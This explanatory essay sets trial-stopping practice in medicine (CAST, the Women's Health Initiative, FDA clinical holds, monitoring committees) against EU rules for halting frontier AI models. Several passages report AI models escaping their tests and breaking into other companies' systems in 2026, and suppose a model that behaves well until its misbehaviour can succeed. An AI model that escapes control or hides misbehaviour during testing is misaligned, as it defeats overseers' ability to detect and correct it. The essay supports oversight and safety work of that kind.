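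*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes a trial whose investigators had planned to test only for benefit. Before the trial started, the monitoring committee added an equally strict boundary for harm, which it did not expect to need. The committee saw its first figures in September 1988, with the groups labelled only X and Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. These were about 5% of the deaths expected in the trial, so the committee made no recommendation and did not ask which group was taking the drugs.

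By the following April, the results had crossed the boundary for harm, and the committee stopped both drugs after about 15% of the expected events had occurred. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 33 deaths from irregular heartbeats and cardiac arrests among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, against 9 among 725 on placebo. Deaths from all causes totaled 56 in the drug group and 22 in the placebo group.

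The trial could arguably have stopped in September, because the reported deaths, 3 against 19, would have crossed the boundary. But clinics had not yet reported all their deaths, and the complete count for that date, 10 against 22, would not have crossed it. DeMets and Friedman point out that stopping in September would have put the committee in a very awkward position once the missing reports arrived.

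Moricizine continued in a redesigned trial that had a placebo group from the start of treatment. In the first two weeks, 15 patients on the drug and 3 on placebo died suddenly. Conditional power for the main comparison had also fallen below 10%, and in July 1991 the committee stopped that trial too.

### The hormone trial

The Women's Health Initiative tested whether oestrogen and progestin, hormones that many women took after the menopause, prevented heart disease. It randomised 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 and was due to follow them for about eight and a half years. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reports that the trial used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, with a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit and a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm. Monitoring eight outcomes, like checking the data repeatedly, makes a false result more likely,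 so the investigators tightened the limits for every harm except breast cancer, the one they had most expected. They also kept a combined index of good and bad outcomes.

On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, the committee recommended stopping the trial. Breast cancer had crossed its stopping boundary, and the combined index showed more harm than benefit. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were 8 more breast cancers, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 7 more cases of coronary heart disease than on placebo. There were also 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures, and overall deaths were no higher.

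The risk to each woman was small, and a committee that watched only deaths would have had no reason to stop the trial. Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*, say that the committee noticed an unexpected danger to the heart early on but deliberated for several years. The women on hormones had a 26% higher rate of breast cancer when the trial stopped, and the increase persisted, at 28%, in the long-term follow-up that *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* cites. A parallel trial of oestrogen alone, which the committee had allowed to continue, eventually found fewer breast cancers, so stopping only one of the treatments was right.

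### The brain stent trial

The SAMMPRIS trial tested the Wingspan stent, a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery in the brain. US regulators had already approved it. The trial compared intensive drug treatment alone with the same treatment plus the stent, in patients who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning stroke. The investigators planned to enrol 764 patients and expected the stent to cut the risk of stroke or death by 35%.

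*Stenting versus Aggressive Medical Therapy for Intracranial Arterial Stenosis* (Chimowitz, Lynn and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial with two planned interim checks for benefit but "no prespecified stopping rules for safety". The trial's monitoring committee did receive monthly reports, and in April 2011 it recommended ending enrolment, which had reached 451 patients. Within 30 days, 14.7% of the stent group had suffered a stroke or died, compared with 5.8% of those on drug treatment alone. If enrolment had continued, the trial would have had a 1% chance of showing the hoped-for benefit. Patients on drugs alone had also done better than the researchers predicted, which made the early strokes in the stent group harder to justify.

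SAMMPRIS had no stopping boundary, but the independent group monitoring its data correctly decided to act. Even when trials have boundaries, committees treat them as advice. CARET, a trial of beta-carotene in smokers and asbestos workers, ended 21 months early without meeting its stopping criteria, because its signs of harm matched those of a Finnish trial that had just finished. This flexibility would be riskier in an AI company, where the people deciding might want the work to continue.

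### Trials that stop early exaggerate

Trials that stop early for benefit exaggerate that benefit on average, because they stop only if their results so far are very good, and some of those results are partly due to luck. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 that addressed the same questions but did not stop early. On average, the relative risk (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials showed a treatment cutting risk by 20%, a stopped trial would typically show a cut of 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and having a formal stopping rule did not remove it.

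Several statisticians objected to the comparison. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, likened it to moving the patients who did well into the treatment group after the experiment was over. Trials stop early because their results are good, so the remaining trials are bound to look worse. In reply, Bassler and colleagues pointed to a second comparison, which included the stopped trials in the average and gave a ratio of 0.85. That figure is probably fairer, and it still makes a 20% cut in risk look like a 32% cut. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that stopped trials tend to exaggerate the benefit, but argued that statisticians can correct for this, and that it would be wrong to keep giving patients an inferior treatment just to get a more precise estimate.

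The same thing should happen when work stops because of harm. The measurement that triggered the halt will tend to be worse than the true value, partly by chance, so a second measurement will usually look better even if nobody has fixed anything. So if an AI developer halts after an alarming test result, repeats the test and gets a milder one, it shouldn't treat the improvement alone as a reason to resume.

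### What carries over to AI

These methods work for AI when developers can count bad events and compare the count with a baseline. A company could set a stopping boundary, then run a new model and its predecessor through the same 10,000 tasks and count how often each tries to get round a security control. This is easier than a medical trial in one way, because the company can repeat the experiment overnight without harming patients. But the company also has to avoid repeating a test until the model passes. A dangerous model that fails a test 80% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts.

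Control groups are harder to arrange for harm in the outside world. More than 3,000 patients had taken the two drugs in studies before CAST without any sign of the danger, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). Heart patients often die suddenly anyway, so researchers could see the extra deaths only by comparison with a placebo group. If cyberattacks rise after a company releases a model, researchers have no comparable world without the model to check against. They can run smaller experiments, such as giving AI to half of a group of volunteers and seeing whether that half gets further with a dangerous task. These experiments test whether a model helps people do harm, but provide little evidence about whether it will do harm on its own.

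Rare harms are harder to rule out. If a harm has probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. So after *n* uses without the harm, drug safety researchers can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*n*. They call this the rule of three. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, for example, finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would have shown only that the rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. Showing that a harm happens less than once in a million uses takes three million uses with no cases, or about 4.7 million with one case.

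Three million tests would cost $300,000 at ten cents each, which a frontier developer can easily afford, but $300 million if each test is a long task that costs $100 to run. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, since a model used 100 million times a day would still cause up to 100 cases daily.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no adverse effects does not show a treatment to be harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked and for how long. A dangerous drug will usually harm some patients before others because their bodies differ, but copies of an AI model have the same weights. If a flaw appears only in a situation that none of the tests include, three million clean tests provide no evidence about it, and every copy may fail when the situation arises. A new version of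 the model also restarts the count of clean tests, at least in part.

The rule of three is nearly useless for a catastrophe that could happen only once. A company would need 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that it met the AI Futures Project's limit of 1% a month, and it would have replaced its models many times in that period. A stopping boundary for the catastrophe itself makes no sense, because no one could review the data again after it happened.

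Developers therefore have to watch for something that comes before the catastrophe, such as a dangerous ability or a minor incident. Medical researchers call this kind of measurement a surrogate, and CAST shows the danger of relying on one. Extra heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. Researchers discovered this because they could count deaths. Nobody can check in the same way whether good behaviour in tests predicts that a much more capable model will be safe.

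The usual standard of proof in trials is also wrong for AI. Trials limit the risk of a false alarm to 5% but allow a larger risk of missing a real effect. SAMMPRIS had a 20% chance of missing the benefit it was designed to detect. With AI, missing a real danger could be far worse than halting for no reason, so a halt can be worthwhile even if the probability of catastrophe is below 1%, though evidence that weak would never count as significant in a trial.

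Dose escalation is a better model for AI than large trials. Researchers start well below the dose they fear, increase it in small steps, and stop after two bad reactions without waiting for proof. The break-ins by AI agents into real computer systems in the summer of 2026 were comparable to these reactions, because they were noticeable but survivable. But dose escalation works because most drugs make people ill before they kill them, and the illness appears while researchers are still watching. An AI model might behave well until it is capable enough for its misbehaviour to succeed, and one training run might raise its abilities by much more than a cautious dose increase.

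## Who has the power to stop a medical trial

Someone has to decide to stop a trial, even when its results cross a stopping boundary. A data monitoring committee watches the results and advises the sponsor, which is the company, university or agency that started the trial and takes responsibility for it. The committee knows the most about the results but has no authority to end the trial. The sponsor decides whether to follow the committee's advice, although it has the most to gain from continuing and normally can't see the results. An ethics board can withdraw its approval for the hospital it oversees, and a government regulator can order the whole trial to stop.

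### The committee that sees the results

The idea of a monitoring committee dates from 1967, when advisers to the US National Institutes of Health reasoned that somebody had to watch a trial's results to protect the patients, but that the people running the trial could not be fully objective about those results. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), strongly recommends a committee if patients in the trial are at risk of death or serious illness. US rules require one only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. The international standard for running trials, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), also leaves the choice to the sponsor.

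Most members of a trial's data monitoring committee are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician. A high-risk trial may add an ethicist. Under the FDA's 2006 guidance, which is still the final version, a committee can have as few as three members and may include someone who has the disease but is not in the trial. Members should have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor apart from their fee, and should not be treating patients in the trial. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too.

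The sponsor still picks the committee's members, sets their task and pays them, so the FDA concedes that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent" of the sponsor. Stricter rules could exclude the researchers who know most about a disease, because they have usually worked at some point with the companies that make drugs for it, and a committee without them might miss a danger.

The committee's members and the sponsor agree on a written charter before the committee sees any results, and ideally before the first patient joins. The charter sets how often the committee meets, what data it receives, who votes, who may attend, and what it may recommend. It also contains the statistical criteria for stopping early. The committee should not redesign the trial once it has seen how each group is doing, because it could then steer the trial towards a particular answer.

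During the trial, normally only the committee and the statistician who prepares its reports see the results separated by treatment group. The main reason is that sponsors often have to change a trial partway through, and knowing the results could influence those changes. For example, a sponsor might consider whether to stop recruiting older patients because another study suggests that the drug works poorly in them. If the sponsor already knows how older patients are doing in its own trial, nobody can tell afterwards whether that knowledge affected the decision. Doctors who knew the early trend might also recruit different patients. The FDA worries that even one well-meaning employee could give the results away through a facial expression. It treats results as revealed even if the groups are labelled only A and B.

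Committee meetings therefore have two parts. The sponsor can attend the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and missing data, but leaves before the closed session, where the committee discusses the results. The committee looks at benefits as well as harms, since a side effect that would be unacceptable in a useless drug may be tolerable in one that saves lives.

The committee usually recommends that the trial continue unchanged. It can also recommend changing the trial, suspending it until the committee has resolved some uncertainty, or ending it. The sponsor makes the final decision, but ignoring a warning would be risky. When a recommendation concerns serious, unexpected harm, US rules require the sponsor to investigate whether it must report the recommendation to the FDA, and the FDA can ask for the committee's records once the trial is over. This oversight is weaker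 while the trial is running, because the FDA depends largely on the sponsor to pass the warning on.

In July 2014, the monitoring committee of a French trial of two treatments for septic shock asked for a careful examination of serious adverse events. The sponsor, the Paris public hospital group AP-HP, suspended the trial on the committee's word. According to *Design and conduct of the activated protein C and corticosteroids*, AP-HP never knew which patients were receiving which treatment. The trial later resumed and recruited its last patient in June 2015.

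### The sponsor's own duty to stop

A sponsor can stop its trial at any time, and in some cases it must. Under US federal drug regulations, a sponsor that finds its drug poses "an unreasonable and significant risk" to patients must end the trials that present the risk. It must do so as soon as possible, and within five working days of deciding that they should end. It must also tell the FDA, the ethics boards and every investigator (a doctor running the trial at a particular site) who has taken part.

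The rule for medical devices, 21 CFR 812.46, adds a second deadline. A sponsor must immediately evaluate any unexpected harmful effect of a device (Code of Federal Regulations, 1998; FindLaw's current copy has the same wording). If the sponsor finds that the effect poses an unreasonable risk, it must stop within five working days of the finding and within 15 working days of first hearing about the effect, so a sponsor that takes 12 working days to reach its finding has three left to stop.

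The second deadline discourages sponsors from delaying an unwelcome conclusion. The drug rule has no equivalent, so its five days start only when the sponsor decides that the risk is unreasonable. The device rule still has a gap, because both of its deadlines apply only to a sponsor that has found the risk unreasonable. A sponsor that studied the problem indefinitely would violate the duty to evaluate it promptly, but arguably would not miss the deadline for stopping.

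After a safety halt under the device rule, the sponsor needs approval from both the FDA and the ethics board to restart the trial.

Small trials often have no monitoring committee, so the investigators monitor safety themselves. Setting stopping thresholds in advance can limit their discretion. *Rapid intravenous symptom-inhibiting fentanyl induction (SIFI)*, the plan for a pilot study of people who use illicit fentanyl, requires enrolment to stop if two participants have serious adverse events in their first week that might be related to the study. Enrolment also stops if the study drugs cause problems needing treatment in 5 of the first 10 participants, 10 of the first 20, 15 of the first 30 or 20 of the first 40. The investigators must then revise the plan and get the ethics board's approval before they resume.

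Sponsors halt trials fairly often. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* found that 298 of 9,542 registered drug trials (3.1%) had been suspended, all by their sponsors. Sponsors also stop trials for reasons unrelated to safety, so these figures don't measure how cautious they are. The French septic shock trial, for example, had already stopped once, in 2011, because a manufacturer took one of the trial's drugs off the market.

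### Ethics boards and doctors

An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, has to approve a trial before it can recruit anyone. The international standard recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one with no connection to the institution running the trial. Only members independent of both the sponsor and the investigator should vote.

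The ethics board that approved a trial keeps reviewing it after it starts, more often if the risk to patients is greater, and can suspend or withdraw its approval. US law gives boards this power if researchers break the board's conditions or if patients suffer unexpected serious harm. The board has to give its reasons in writing. Unlike the monitoring committee, it does not need the sponsor's agreement, but it has less information, because it rarely sees results by treatment group. Its power may cover only one hospital. A large trial can have dozens of boards, and if one withdraws its approval, the trial can continue at hospitals whose boards still approve it.

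An individual investigator can also withdraw from a trial without asking the sponsor, but must tell the sponsor, the ethics board and the regulator why. This protects that investigator's patients and warns everyone else, but does not stop the trial elsewhere.

### The regulator's order

The regulator has the most power to stop a trial. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA an application describing the drug, the earlier studies and the planned trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. During a hold on a running trial, no new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) explains that the FDA sometimes lets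 patients continue if the likely benefit outweighs the risk.

eCFR section 312.42 lists the grounds for a hold. The FDA can hold a first-stage trial if patients face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the information given to them is misleading. It can also do so simply because the sponsor hasn't provided enough information to assess the risk. The FDA therefore doesn't have to show that a drug is dangerous, and a sponsor can't count on avoiding a hold by leaving out a study that might look bad. The FDA can also hold a later-stage trial if its design clearly cannot answer the question it was meant to test.

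Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. It can give the order by telephone, but must say which studies the hold covers and briefly explain why. It must send a full written explanation within 30 days.

To restart, the sponsor must correct the problems and send the FDA a complete response. The FDA then has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it won't. The FDA notes that Congress wrote this deadline into law. If the FDA misses it, the sponsor still has to wait, whereas a sponsor can begin a first trial if the FDA doesn't respond. A sponsor that disagrees with the hold can ask for reconsideration, but the hold stays in place in the meantime.

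The FDA can also terminate the application, and the sponsor must then end every trial under it and recall or dispose of the unused drug. Normally the FDA proposes termination, then gives the sponsor 30 days to respond and a chance of a hearing. If the danger is immediate and substantial, the FDA terminates the application before offering a hearing.

Holds are common. In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. The most common reason was a problem with the drug's chemistry or manufacture, followed by concerns about the trial itself and then about toxicity in animals. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. Bioprocess Online (2023), which includes holds on trials already in progress as well as on new applications, reports an average of 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021,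 up from 557 in the years before.

Sponsors can therefore treat a hold as an ordinary setback that they can usually overcome with careful work. It is harder to judge whether the FDA imposes too many holds or too few, partly because outsiders learn about individual holds from the sponsors, as Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* notes.

### The European rules

The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation gives similar powers to each country where a drug trial is running. A country can withdraw its authorisation, suspend the trial or make the sponsor change it. Unless it has to act immediately, it must first ask for the opinion of the sponsor or investigator, who has seven days to reply. A sponsor that halts a trial because the balance of benefit and risk has changed must notify the countries concerned within 15 days, and it needs a new authorisation to restart.

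The Medical Device Regulation gives countries the same choices, with the same seven days for a reply. A sponsor that halts a device trial on safety grounds must inform every country involved within 24 hours. The European deadlines are mostly for reporting a halt, while the American ones also limit how long a sponsor can take to stop the trial.

A restart can be slow when it needs several approvals. The French septic shock trial, which ran under earlier European rules, was suspended in 2011. The investigators then checked the withdrawn drug's results in 411 patients, found no benefit, and proposed to continue testing only the other treatment. The ethics committee agreed in February 2012 and the French regulator in April. Recruitment resumed in May, almost seven months after it had stopped.

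### How device makers judge the risk that remains

The word "unreasonable" in these rules leaves a lot to judgement. ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets out a more systematic procedure. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer decides in advance which combinations it will accept, then lists the ways the device could cause harm and estimates the risk of each.

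A software fault in a pump that delivers a painkiller into a vein could cause a fatal overdose. The manufacturer estimates that this would happen once in 100,000 uses, which is above its limit for a fatal harm. The standard requires it to try changing the design first, perhaps by adding a valve that physically limits the flow. Protective measures such as an alarm come next, and warnings in the manual come last because people don't always read them. The manufacturer then estimates the residual risk and checks whether the changes have created new dangers, such as a valve that sticks and leaves a patient in pain.

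If the remaining risk is still above the limit and the manufacturer has no practicable way to reduce it further, it may go ahead only if the medical benefit outweighs the risk. It also has to judge all the remaining risks together, because a device with fifty individually acceptable faults may not be acceptable as a whole. New evidence from a trial or patients can reopen any of these decisions.

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, in light of the law and accepted practice. This would be a serious weakness if nobody else checked them. In Europe, makers of riskier devices must satisfy an outside body before they can sell, and the law requires them to reduce risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer with lenient criteria may therefore complete every step in the standard and still be unable to sell its device.

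### Why sponsors obey

According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, a company must prove to the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. It normally cannot do this without trials, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that kept giving patients a drug during a hold would be breaking the law to collect data for the same agency that ordered the hold. If the FDA terminated its application, the company would also lose the legal basis for shipping the unapproved drug to doctors. It would therefore risk losing the income from the drug to avoid a delay in receiving it.

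A company gains little by moving a trial abroad. Regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agreed on the ICH standard so that each could accept data from trials in the others' territory. A company can therefore use one set of trials to apply in many countries, but if it breaks the rules in one country, it may spoil its data for all of them.

A company can resist a regulator more easily once its product is on the market. In July 2025, after three patients given gene therapies made by Sarepta Therapeutics had died of liver failure, the FDA put several of the company's trials on hold. It also asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, an approved treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Sarepta could not refuse the holds, because they were orders and the drugs in the trials were unapproved. But it refused the request about Elevidys and kept supplying patients who could still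 walk. It gave way three days later, saying that it needed a productive relationship with the FDA, and a week after that the FDA allowed shipments to those patients to resume. Sarepta probably gave way so quickly because it would need the FDA's approval for future products.

### What AI developers have and lack

Much like a trial sponsor, an AI company starts the work, pays for it and can stop it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. Some companies also give outside evaluators access to their models and staff, which is a step towards a monitoring committee.

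AI developers lack the separation that drug trials have between the people who see the results and the people who profit from continuing. They run most of their own tests, see the scores first and decide what to do about them. They can't work blind as a drug company does, because engineers have to watch how a model behaves to fix it. But a developer could leave a final set of tests to an outside group that kept the questions secret and reported only whether work should continue. The developer then couldn't train the model on the questions or repeat the tests until it passed. The ICH standard has a related safeguard that would be easy to copy. It says the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the trial data, so that nobody can alter the data without leaving a trace.

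AI developers have no equivalent of the local ethics board, and in the United States they do not have to apply to a regulator before training a model. The US government can still intervene, as it did with an order against Anthropic in June 2026. But unlike that order as Anthropic described it, a clinical hold comes with published grounds, written reasons within 30 days and a procedure for getting it lifted. These make it easier for a company to comply without feeling that it has given in to an arbitrary demand.

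Drug companies and AI developers differ most in what they lose by defying a halt. No US law requires a frontier developer to prove that a model is safe before selling it, so the developer has no approval to forfeit. Such a requirement would help, but it would have less force than in medicine, because an unapproved drug earns a company nothing, while a developer can still use an unreleased AI model to help build the next one. To give a halt on internal use the same force as a clinical hold, a regulator would have to refuse approval to any later model built with the halted one, and would need a way to detect that the developer had used it.

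## The European rule that a developer may proceed only if risk is acceptable

Under a European Union rule, a developer judges the risk of its own frontier model and may proceed only if that risk is acceptable. Unlike drugs, frontier models do not need a regulator's approval before they go on sale in the EU. The rule is part of a Code of Practice that companies can choose to sign. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has legal powers that back the Code, and it began to use them in August 2026.

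The Code spells out duties set by the AI Act, an EU law of 2024. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause harm on an EU-wide scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It describes the extra duties in only a few lines, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code, and published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that contains the halt rule. The experts who led the drafting assumed this part would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

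### What a company agrees to do

Under Measure 1.1 of the chapter, a company writes a framework for managing the risks of its models. The framework sets out how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards its models will need as they become more capable, when it expects them to reach the next level of danger, and whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, has a part in the decision to proceed. The company gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

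Measure 4.1 covers the acceptance criteria. Every company has to consider four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large numbers of people; and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It then has to justify why using these tiers will keep both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. When it applies the tiers, it adds a safety margin, because tests may not reveal everything a model can do, the model may improve after the test, and people may find ways round the safeguards.

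Under Measure 4.2, the halt rule, a company may go ahead with developing a model, putting it on the market and/or using it only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, redo the risk assessment from the beginning, and, if necessary, keep the model off the market or withdraw it. The same applies if the company can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

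Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain to the AI Office in detail why the risks are acceptable and what could happen to make that explanation wrong. The company must also explain how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

### One model taken through the steps

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a model called Heron. The company's framework has three tiers for the risk of cyberattacks. A model is in Tier 1 if it can find common flaws in small programs, Tier 2 if it can break into a simulated office network without help in half its attempts, and Tier 3 if it can do the same to a simulated power company with modern defences. The company's existing model is in Tier 1, and the company has forecast that it will have a Tier 2 model within nine months.

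The company runs quick automated tests each time the computation used for training doubles. In one test, Heron breaks into the office network in 42% of its attempts. That is below 50%, but the company treats anything above 40% as Tier 2 to leave a safety margin. Heron doesn't yet have the safeguards the framework requires at that tier, so the company cuts the training environment off from the internet and limits which staff can use the model. It assesses the risk again, finds it acceptable and resumes training.

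Before release, the company has to do a full assessment. Testers try 1,000 times to get hacking help from Heron despite its filters and succeed 30 times, but the framework allows only five successes. The company postpones the release, improves the filters and starts the assessment again. The testers now succeed three times, and the company decides that the risk is acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report with its reasons, and states that those reasons would no longer hold if someone published a reliable way round the filters.

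Six weeks after Heron's release, someone defeats its filters. The company must now update its report and reconsider the risk. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must restrict Heron or withdraw it until the filters work again.

Nobody outside the company had to agree with any of these decisions before customers could use Heron. A company has to send the AI Office its report only by the day of release. The Office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days to deliver the full version, if the company sends its main reasons straight away. An American drug company, by contrast, has to give the regulator 30 days to object before a first trial.

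### The company writes its own test

The Code doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. Heron's developer could have set Tier 2 at 80% instead of 50%, and a rival could use completely different tests. The Code requires a company to justify its choices, but a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to accept its own justification.

The requirement to define a tier that the model has not reached doesn't limit how capable the company's models can become. The company has to say what safeguards each tier would call for, but it doesn't have to name any tier at which it would stop. If Heron's successor reaches Tier 3, the company can add a Tier 4 and continue, as long as it can argue that its safeguards are good enough.

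One reason to let developers write the criteria is that they know their models best. Another is that a numerical limit regulators set in 2025 might already be useless, because the tests behind it would have become too easy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's minimum standard for managing risk "goes far beyond current industry practices". The AI Office also receives every signatory's framework, so it can compare them and question a company whose limits are unusually loose.

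Like AI developers, medical device makers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, which they do under ISO 14971, but Europe requires an outside body to check riskier devices before they are sold. The AI Office does not have to check a developer's criteria, and when it does, the model will usually have been released already. Its willingness to challenge companies therefore matters more than the wording of Measure 4.1.

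The Code mostly uses a total-risk test, but it has some exceptions. A company does not have to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, which is a marginal-risk argument. A company can also skip some of the outside testing and reporting if its new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the Code came out can count as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, provided nothing else suggests its risks are unacceptable. But the company has to know the reference model's internal details, so it generally can't use a rival's secret model as the reference.

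### Whether training has to stop

Measure 4.2 covers development, so a company that finds the risk of a partly trained model unacceptable is not supposed to simply continue developing it. But the steps the Code lists mostly concern the model's availability on the market. The company can decline to release the model, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, and must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The list does not mention pausing a training run or stopping staff from using the model.

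A company would have a weak case for arguing that "and/or" allows it to hold back the release and go on training. The list begins with "in particular", so it isn't complete, and the Code says it should be interpreted in light of its purpose. The company also has to make the risks acceptable before it proceeds. But stopping all training could be counterproductive, because some safeguards, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, are a kind of training. The most sensible reading is that the company must stop whatever part of the work is creating the unacceptable risk. With Heron, that could mean ending its practice at hacking while continuing to train it to refuse dangerous requests. A regulator would find it much easier to prove a breach if the Code said this explicitly.

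The timing of the assessments is a bigger weakness. The Code requires a full assessment at least before release, and again when something important changes afterwards. During development, it requires only the lighter tests, which can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's quality standards for evaluations. If the results are worrying, the company should test more thoroughly or carry out the full assessment, but it decides what counts as worrying. A company could therefore finish a model before properly examining whether the risks are acceptable, even though it is allowed to develop the model only if it has found that they are.

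A model that the company never releases may not get a full assessment. Anthropic's "Model 2", for example, had no release date by which an assessment would have been due. The Code does count a company's use of its own model as "use". It also requires a company reporting on a released model to describe how it has used that model to build or test others, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of AI. The AI Office might therefore learn something about an internal model from the report on a public one, but not necessarily in time to prevent harm.

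### How far the Act reaches before release

The Code cannot extend the law it is based on, however well it is drafted. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models that exist only for scientific research. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from the "development", sale or use of their models. It is hard to see how a developer could do that if the Act did not apply before release.

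*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2 that would bring internal use within the law, along with the objections to them, and finds the research exception particularly complex. The case for applying the Act is probably strongest for a model that the company already sells or is preparing to sell. Its developer has duties under Article 55 and must have taken some steps during development to meet them. The case is weakest for a research prototype that the company will never sell.

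The break-ins of summer 2026 raise this problem, because one of the models that escaped from OpenAI's tests into Hugging Face's systems was such a prototype. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts such testing out of the Commission's reach. However, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

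The Act does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", which it defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An escape in which a model attacks another company's servers happens in the real world but does not fit that definition well. If the lawyers are right, the European rule does not cover the stage at which both companies lost control of their models, and the EU would have to change the Act to cover it.

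### The powers behind the Code

Article 55 applies to every developer of a model with systemic risk covered by the Act, whether or not the developer has signed the Code. Developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and tampering. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that has not signed may use other methods. The company must then convince the Commission that those methods are adequate.

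If the Commission suspects a problem, it can start by requesting documents under Article 91. If the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it under Article 92. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can also evaluate a model before release, though a developer does not have to wait for it to do so.

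Article 93 contains the power to halt, which lets the Commission request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also request new safeguards if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

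Article 93 calls these measures requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. It can also fine a developer for breaking its duties under the Act, denying access to a model, withholding information or giving misleading answers. In each case, the developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

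Like the Code, Article 93 is aimed at the market. It does not mention training or internal use. The Commission might be able to request a pause in training by calling it a safeguard, but a developer could challenge this in court, and no court has yet ruled on the point. A recall would also apply only in the EU, so Heron's developer could comply fully and still sell the model in the United States and use it in California to build the next one.

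### Who signed and how the text changed

By August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the halt rule, and rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers signed.

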